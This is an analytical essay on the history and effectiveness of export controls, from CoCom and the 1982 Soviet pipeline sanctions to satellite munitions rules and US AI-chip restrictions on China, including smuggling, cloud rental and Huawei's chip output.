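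In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, Galeev and Sastry conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they later call the results mixed and spend much of the article on smuggling. Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical. They argue that CoCom's lists kept growing, that members broke the rules, and that the Soviet Union got much of what it wanted anyway. They argue that CoCom failed if it was supposed to stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal, though it may have helped the West keep its technological lead.

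Estimates of that lead differ too much for anyone to say with any confidence how many years of it CoCom added. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, put the American lead in electronics at two to five years and gave the controls part of the credit. In the 1980s the department calculated that Soviet spying and buying had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

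The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it obtained. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants and the state tourism company might all be competing for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno describe managers at a chemical plant who made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. So the West would probably have had some of the technological lead that defenders credit to CoCom even without it.

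Some leaks came from companies in member countries. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier requests but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Even under multilateral controls, one company's willingness to sell can lead another to sell.

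CoCom's members had agreed only to withhold technology with military uses, and the other members resented American attempts to use export controls to punish Soviet behaviour. They often disagreed with the United States over oil and gas equipment, because it sometimes restricted items that CoCom allowed.

### Rotors for a Soviet pipeline

The pipeline was to run 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to the western Soviet border, and supply West Germany, France, Italy and Austria for 25 years. European and Japanese companies would provide pipe and machinery, much of it on credit. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, summarises the Reagan administration's objections that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the earnings on Western technology. The European governments wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil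 and to get orders for their struggling factories.

Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the line needed about 40 compressor stations. The compressors would run on gas turbines that burned a little of the gas from the pipe. The Soviet Union ordered 120 large 25-megawatt turbines from Nuovo Pignone in Italy, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and John Brown in Britain. All three used a design by General Electric, which was to send them the rotors, the spinning part of the turbine. One other company, Alsthom-Atlantique in France, had a licence to make these rotors and had a Soviet order for 40.

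In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. GE lost permission to ship $175 million worth of rotors and other parts. Alsthom could still make rotors, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licences. The extension also covered contracts already signed.

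Alsthom had a factory and needed no further help from GE, which had handed over all the drawings and specifications in 1980. Even so, the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) judged that most of the European companies would probably have obeyed the ban if their governments had not intervened. John Brown was in the worst position. Losing its Soviet contract would cost it about $250 million and bankrupt the subsidiary that made turbines. Defying the United States might do the same, since all its turbines used GE components.

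In July France ordered its companies to deliver, and in early August Britain did the same under a law against foreign interference in British trade. Italy said its companies would honour their contracts. West Germany said it had no power to order AEG-Kanis either way, but made clear that it wanted the turbines delivered. When Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French subsidiary to stop work on 21 compressors, the French government used a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services. The first three compressors soon left Le Havre on a freighter.

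Washington responded by cutting off the subsidiary and another French supplier, Creusot-Loire, from all American goods, services and technology. Several senior officials then urged Reagan to soften the penalties, and those imposed from September covered only American oil and gas equipment and technology. By 5 October Washington had penalised companies in all four European countries for shipping equipment. Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) lists several failures behind the episode, among them that the administration never made its goals clear, did not agree internally on what they were, and did not anticipate the resistance.

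### Did the sanctions delay the gas?

The administration predicted that the embargo would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1982 that the embargo was unlikely to cause a significant delay by itself. The CIA's forecast fell between the two. It expected the first deliveries on time in late 1984, because existing pipelines could carry at least 6 billion cubic metres more a year, but it expected the new line to reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year later than without the sanctions.

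The CIA calculated that the Soviet gas pipeline could deliver about 25 billion cubic metres a year, 85% of its planned capacity, well before the Soviet Union had installed every compressor turbine. That was more gas than the Europeans were likely to buy in the late 1980s. In February 1982, an intelligence officer had already complained in *Some Perspectives on the Pipeline* (Ernst, 1982) that people who insisted on precise estimates of the delay were losing sight of how many options the Soviet Union had.

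The outcome does not settle whether the sanctions delayed the pipeline. According to Asia Business Daily's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe*, the Soviet Union completed the line two years after Reagan lifted the sanctions, which would be roughly on schedule. But a line can be called complete once the pipe is welded together, even if many of the compressors are missing, and in mid-1984 workers were still building the compressor stations. Any delay could also have come from a fire in December 1983, which destroyed control equipment at the Urengoy compressor station. Western experts quoted in Time's *East-West* thought the fire would set the project back perhaps six months. If the sanctions delayed anything, it was probably the last part of the line's capacity, which the customers did not yet need.

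The American company Caterpillar lost business in the way that critics of unilateral controls describe. It had a licence to sell the Soviet Union 200 pipelayers, the machines that lower pipe into a trench, for $80 million. After the embargo, the Soviet Union bought similar machines from Komatsu in Japan, which had contracts for 900 in total. Komatsu already made them in quantity, the Japanese government allowed the sales, and the machines suited the Soviet Union just as well. The CIA expected no serious shortage.

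Replacing the turbines was much harder. The CIA's *USSR* (1984), a review of Soviet turbine production, found that Soviet industry had failed to mass-produce large pipeline turbines in the 1970s, partly because the gas ministry preferred Western ones and could usually get them. The embargo made the problem a national priority. The CIA estimated that annual production of pipeline turbines rose from about 1,000 MW in 1981 to 2,100 MW in 1983. An aircraft engine factory in Kazan helped by converting engines from retired airliners. The Soviet press said that engineers had devised the conversion in six weeks, but the CIA traced the work back to about 1979.

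This crash programme led factories to put off turbines for power stations and chemical plants, and suppliers to the nuclear industry had to make pipeline parts although nuclear construction was already late. The CIA also doubted that the new turbines matched Western ones, and expected them to break down often at first. Supporters of the sanctions had hoped for something like this. Gayner, in *Standing Firm on the Pipeline*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the sanctions would raise the project's cost and leave the Soviet Union with inferior substitutes.

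He was partly right, but the substitutes mattered less on the export pipeline than he had hoped. The Soviet Union still preferred Western turbines when it had a choice. After the sanctions ended, it planned to put 99 of the European turbines in 33 stations and its own turbines in only seven. It kept the other 21 European turbines for domestic pipelines and ordered 21 more from Nuovo Pignone.

The longer-term effect was worse for the United States. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would need about 9,000 MW of turbines for new pipelines in 1986–90, while five years of Soviet production at the 1983 rate would come to 10,500 MW. It therefore expected the Soviet Union to depend much less on Western suppliers. Before the embargo, the Soviet Union operated 242 turbines of American design and relied on an American company for spare parts. It repeatedly asked for those deliveries to resume,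 which suggests that it did depend on them, but the United States had used this leverage in a dispute that it abandoned within a year.

### Satellites without American parts

In the pipeline dispute, the United States claimed authority over turbines because they used an American design. With satellites, it claimed authority over anything that contained an American part, so foreign manufacturers could avoid the restrictions by using parts from other countries.

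Congress passed the satellite law in 1998, and it took effect in 1999. It moved commercial satellites and their components from the Commerce Department's list back to the Munitions List and took away the President's power to move them off again. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that these were the only dual-use items that a law required the government to control as weapons. A European company that used an American component in a satellite needed American permission to re-export the whole satellite, because the munitions rules, unlike the Commerce rules, make no exception for products with a small share of American content.

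In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced plans to build an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no parts subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the Munitions List. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. European companies had the knowledge and the factories, their governments let them sell, and some customers bought, so all four conditions for a supply shift were met. James Lewis, an analyst in Washington, later used this history to argue against controls on AI chips.

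The best official evidence on the American side comes from a survey that the government required space companies to answer in 2007. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) analysed replies from 202 of 274 companies and business units. It reported that since 1999 the American share of satellite manufacturing had fallen by 20% for all commercial communications satellites and by 10% for those in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The summary does not specify whether these are percentage points, so if the share started at 60%, a fall of 20% could leave it at 40% or at 48%.

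The figure for geosynchronous satellites is probably the better guide. Satellites in lower orbits are often ordered by the dozen, so one large contract can change the total for years. Even the geosynchronous market is small enough that shares fluctuate widely. If customers order 20 satellites in a year, each one accounts for five percentage points of market share.

The companies also reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the munitions rules. As with encryption, the control did harm even though the government refused few licences. It refused less than 1% of the companies' applications in 2003–2006, so most of the loss came from delay. An agreement to give a foreign customer technical help took over three months to approve on average.

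Estimates of the total loss vary widely:

| Source | Period | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force Research Laboratory survey | Apparently 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion |
| The Space Review | From 1999 to the mid-2000s | $2.5–6.0 billion |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion |

Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* gives the trade association's figure, which works out to about $2 billion a year. That is more than three times the annual rate in the official survey, although the two may not cover the same sales. The association was campaigning to change the law, and SpaceNews reported that only 20 of its member companies had answered a survey it used to make its case. The companies in the official survey also had an interest in the result, since they wanted looser rules.

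### The slump and European policy

The satellite law took effect shortly before a severe slump in the telecommunications industry, the main customer for commercial satellites. The slump explains some of the fall in American sales, but it explains the fall in market share less well, because European manufacturers lost orders too. It could still have changed market shares if American companies' usual customers cut back more than others, or if manufacturers short of orders competed harder on price.

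European industrial policy is harder to separate from the American export control. The European Space Agency had a policy of helping European companies compete in satellite communications, and it would presumably have supported them whatever Congress did. But some American companies said in the 2007 survey that the agency had directed European manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States and paid for the development of competing products. They thought its aim was to avoid the munitions rules, to build up European industry, or both. If avoiding the rules was part of the aim, some of the European subsidy was a response to the American control.

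American companies named export controls as the biggest barrier to foreign sales, ahead of other countries' preference for local suppliers. Their answers show what they believed, but don't establish why customers chose other suppliers. The timing of Alcatel's rise and its decision to advertise the absence of American parts make it likely that American manufacturers lost some sales because of the control, but the surveys and market shares don't show how many.

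The export restrictions did limited damage to the American space industry as a whole. From 2003 to 2006, total sales grew, the workforce grew by 22%, and exports brought in less than 10% of revenue each year. Companies did most of their business at home, much of it with the armed forces. The burden was heavier for smaller suppliers, which had to follow the same rules with less revenue to cover the cost.

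### What China could learn from a launch

Supporters of the law worried more about rockets than satellites. Rockets that launch satellites use much of the same technology as long-range missiles. In the 1990s American companies sent satellites to China for launch on its Long March rockets, some of which failed. The Cox Committee concluded that two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had given Chinese engineers unlicensed help in understanding the failures. It found that this help had made the rockets more reliable and could be useful for missiles.

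On this view, keeping American engineers from teaching China how to improve its missiles was worth the lost satellite sales. The argument is serious because advice from people who have investigated many launches is much harder to find than a satellite. The law therefore required government monitors for launches outside NATO and a few other allied countries, and made the companies pay for them.

The Departments of Defense and State accepted part of this reasoning in 2012. They wanted most communications satellites removed from the Munitions List but recommended that help with foreign launches stay on it. They also found that the monitoring rules matched the risks poorly. A company had to guard a special table in Russia even after the satellite had been moved from it to the rocket. But the law did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers while they discussed how to modify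 a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

A government can restrict launch advice without requiring a munitions licence for a satellite sold to a friendly country. The 2007 survey found that American companies were losing market share in allied countries, where customers had good alternatives and posed little of the risk that concerned Congress.

European satellites gave China a way around part of the control. In 2007 a Long March rocket launched Chinasat 6B, a communications satellite that Alcatel's successor had built without American parts. China got the satellite and kept its rocket in commercial use. It did not get American engineers at the launch site, so the sale does not show that China replaced the know-how that Congress wanted to protect. Public evidence cannot show how much China's missile programme would have gained from launching more American satellites.

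The two departments thought the satellites they wanted to release could help a country with little experience in space build basic military communications. China had put a person in orbit in 2003, so it needed such help less than most. The departments also argued that strict controls would not stop other countries, including possible adversaries, from developing satellites. When those countries avoided American parts, the United States would learn less about what they were building.

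Congress returned authority over commercial satellites to the President in a law that took effect in January 2013, and in 2014 the government moved most communications satellites and many components to the Commerce list. Help with launches remained under munitions controls. The 2013 law still barred exporting these satellites to China or launching them there without a presidential waiver. American manufacturers could sell to allied customers under easier rules, but a European company that wanted to use a Chinese rocket still had a reason to avoid American parts.

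## AI chips: the rules since 2022 and the ways around them

European manufacturers responded to the satellite controls by leaving out American parts, but Chinese AI companies have mostly kept trying to get American chips. They have bought versions designed to fall just under the legal limits, bought banned chips from smugglers, and rented chips in data centres abroad.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working in parallel, often for weeks. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. The foreign direct product rules let the United States control these chips even if they never enter the country. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this power to limit Chinese companies' compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

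The first rule required a licence to send China a chip that reached both of two limits, one for calculating speed and one, set at 600 gigabytes a second, for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100 reached both limits.

Nvidia then made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They did AI calculations as fast as the originals but exchanged data with each other at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence. The slower connections made training less efficient, but good programmers could work around much of this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

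### The performance formula

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in November 2023 by dropping the limit on data exchange and introducing two measures.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it does about twice as many, which gives practically the same result. (Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. The formula ignores this shortcut.)

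Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip was restricted for China if it met any of these tests:

- Its TPP was at least 4,800.
- Its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6.
- Its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

The density tests addressed a weakness of the computer controls in the 1990s, when a buyer could link several machines that were each below the limit. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit, but the rule would still restrict it because its density would still be 19.4.

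Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its die is as large as the H100's, so its performance density is only 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Data exchange with other chips (gigabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
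| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |

By this measure a buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match one H100. But the H20 is much better at running a finished model than its TPP suggests. To produce each word, the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, and the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100. The TPP formula, like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, did not include memory speed.

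SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* puts legal shipments of chips made for China, including the H20 and AMD's MI308X, at over a million. If all of them had been H20s, together they would have had the total processing performance (TPP) of about 150,000 H100s.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The 2023 changes also required a licence to sell restricted chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. They did not stop such a company from renting the same chips from somebody else.

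The next major rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The restriction was mainly meant to hinder Chinese chipmakers. Chinese buyers could still get this memory inside a finished H20 chip.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to deal with third countries too. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also covered some AI models. Companies from 18 close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to TechSpot, the rule would also have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation.

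A companion rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required chip factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless there was evidence that it was not. This made it harder for a Chinese designer to order such a chip from a foreign factory under a false description.

Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That decision left smuggling through third countries and renting chips largely unaddressed.

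It also caused confusion about an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licences. BIS (2026) said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

### From the H20 ban to H200 licences

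In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those exports. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the U.S. government taking 25%. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and is 6.7 times as fast as the chip the administration had blocked eight months earlier.

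BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the regulations in January. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. This time the government seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remained over the TPP limit.

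BIS set demanding conditions. A laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and the applicant had to list any remote users with ties to China or several other countries. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026.

### Smuggling through third countries

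A smuggler typically orders chips through a company in a country where the sale needs no licence, then sends them on to China. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for, but got them anyway.

One way to spot such a buyer is to check whether it had access to enough data-centre capacity to run the chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in the case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Grunewald calculates that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

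The American authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that they suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department started the investigation, and the Justice Department later took it over.

According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times his estimate for licensed H200s. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were there. It said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the chips Nvidia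 could not find in its first audit did not necessarily go to China.

The best-known estimate of total smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to get around the rules.

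The 1.5-gigawatt figure measures electrical power. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s, or about 840,000 B200s, which use more power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all data centres in China, including those not used for AI, at over 24 gigawatts.

SemiAnalysis tracks the production and destination of AI chips, and finds that many more leave the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. But chips in a data centre missing from the firm's records would look as if they had been smuggled.

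Trade statistics provide some supporting evidence. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis in December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The gap shows that a lot of servers took an indirect route, but not how many were restricted, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

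Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

$11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each held eight B200s and drew 14 kilowatts, they would need about 0.4 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the total SemiAnalysis estimates. The 40,000 licensed H200s would fill only 5,000 servers, so they could not explain most of the trade. The chips that account for the rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must have arrived in earlier years or by routes these statistics miss. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but the detailed evidence is in data they sell to subscribers. The public figures make large-scale smuggling very likely but do not confirm the full estimate.

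### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that could not import H100s could still legally use thousands of them in another country over a network. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS said its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated this position in 2014. Remote use was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was based in China.

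Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved some of their training to leased data centres in Southeast Asia. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore calling this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted both to use the best hardware and to follow the rules. SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, though not all of it was for Chinese tenants.

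ByteDance also rented chips in Europe. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, used company filings to trace them to a data centre in Norway run by Nscale, a British firm. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

Chinese companies could even buy chips through a subsidiary in the United States, keep them there, and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

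Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total by over 60%. The percentage is high because King projected that China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. If China owned 5 units for every 100 in the United States, renting 3 of those 100 would add 60%. This calculation shows what is possible, but does not measure actual rentals. Grunewald's estimate puts smuggled and rented chips together at almost half of China's AI compute.

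One argument for leaving remote access open, made by Patel and colleagues, is that American companies earn the profits and the United States can monitor what Chinese laboratories do and cut them off almost instantly. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the government may have left the gap open for similar reasons.

But a customer that has finished training a model can copy its weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the model elsewhere. Cutting the customer off after that prevents further training on those chips but doesn't stop it from using the model.

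### Diversion is not a supply shift

The smuggling suggests that Chinese companies can't easily buy equally good chips from other suppliers, since they would otherwise have little reason to deal with smugglers. Critics sometimes cite it as proof that the chip controls merely send China to other suppliers, but a smuggled B200 is still an Nvidia chip, and Nvidia still got paid for it, even if the official buyer was a shell company in Singapore. The Russian weapons laboratory that obtained IBM computers illegally in the 1990s was in much the same position as these Chinese companies.

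Smuggling shows that enforcement was weak. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, it was very weak, and the controls denied China far less compute than they appeared to.

The rental companies took advantage of the fact that the law didn't cover renting, which the government could change. Renting was legal, so it wasn't smuggling. It also wasn't a supply shift, because the chips were the same.

### The November 2026 rule

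BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could skip most of the normal consultation because it issued the rule as an "interim final" rule. The public could comment only after the rule was in force.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's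 2,000 B200s in Norway total about 72 million, six times the threshold.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between linked buildings. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that fills up with European customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of its chips to a Chinese one. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports.

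To deal with smuggling, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The government can add countries to the list, and threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, although it revived part of that rule's approach to third countries.

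Several ways around the rule remain. It does not cover "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users. ByteDance could plausibly need many chips for that, and BIS would have to find out what the company was running on them. Inspectors had the same difficulty with exported computers in the 1990s. A Chinese company could apparently also rent chips below the threshold in several unlinked data centres, though this would be a poor way to train a single large model.

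The rules also still leave a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies could legally build data centres and use them from abroad as of December, according to Nanos and colleagues. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it is also meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", so some disputes may concern contracts signed before the rule existed.

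The rule first affected suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this business may return if the government grants licences or other customers take the chips.

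Tighter control may also change what Chinese companies want to buy. Patel and colleagues, who opposed closing off remote access, thought that such access made China at least slightly less motivated to use its own chips. If the new rule works, Chinese companies will have more reason to use Chinese chips, even if they are worse.

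## AI chips: can China supply itself?

China easily meets two of the four conditions for a supply shift in AI chips. Its engineers know how the chips work, and Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, is keen to sell to Chinese customers. But China struggles to make enough good chips, and it is unclear how many customers would choose them if they could freely buy Nvidia's.

### From a design to a working chip

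A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern by projecting light onto a coated silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so more transistors fit into the same area. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous generation of machines uses 193 nanometres. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. It spent about two decades developing them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China.

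SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, therefore has to print the finest layers with the older machines, in several passes that must line up almost perfectly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, says pushing this method further would slow production and raise costs. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030, and does not expect China to have its own EUV machines before then.

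Even a factory with the right machines has to learn to use them well. Some of the dies (individual pieces of silicon) on every wafer have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. An 800-square-millimetre AI chip has 5.84 times the area, all of which must be free of defects, so its yield is 0.7^5.84, or about 12%.

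SMIC does not publish its yields, so the 70% is only an assumption. But Huawei seems to have shrunk its dies because of this problem. Its Ascend 910C, the best chip it sold in 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

Engineers improve yields mainly by making chips, finding out why some fail and adjusting the process. Published papers are a poor substitute for this experience. To get around its lack of EUV machines, Huawei plans to stack two layers of transistors, and its schedule shows how much practice it expects to need. It began in 2026 with a phone chip, which it says has 54% more transistors per unit area than the previous one. Phone chips are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions, so the factories will get plenty of practice before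 Huawei uses the technique in an AI chip, which it does not plan to do until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser layers in 2028.

Another obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies and connecting the stack to the processor with thousands of tiny wires. China has made fast progress in ordinary memory. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) helped raise China's share of the world market from almost nothing to 5% in five years. HBM is harder to make, and in late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was making it in volume yet.

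### Chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan

The controls on chipmaking tools became partly multilateral because Chinese companies had got around the unilateral ones. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) finds that when the United States first restricted sales to certain Chinese companies, those companies bought more lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government restricted these sales only several years later, under American pressure. Since 2023 it has required licences for the better of the older machines as well, and Japan has required them for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. China can't simply turn to another foreign seller, because the only other one that makes such lithography machines is Nikon, which is Japanese.

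But the three countries do not control all the same exports. Epoch AI reviewed the tools that Huawei's suppliers need for stacking layers. American rules restrict the etching machines that Lam Research makes for one step, but Tokyo Electron can sell its version. The machines that bond the layers together are mostly uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Some of those machines may not have been for Huawei's project, but Huawei has chosen a method that relies on tools it can still buy.

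China is also making more of its own chipmaking tools. The American government accepted in 2015 that Chinese etching machines were comparable to American ones, and the Chinese company NAURA now sells both etching and deposition machines. Lithography has proved much harder. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry analyst who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck.

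### What Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the figure is still only 6%. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce, which would put the Chinese total at about 5% of Nvidia's.

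Huawei could not have made nearly so many chips with Chinese HBM alone:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
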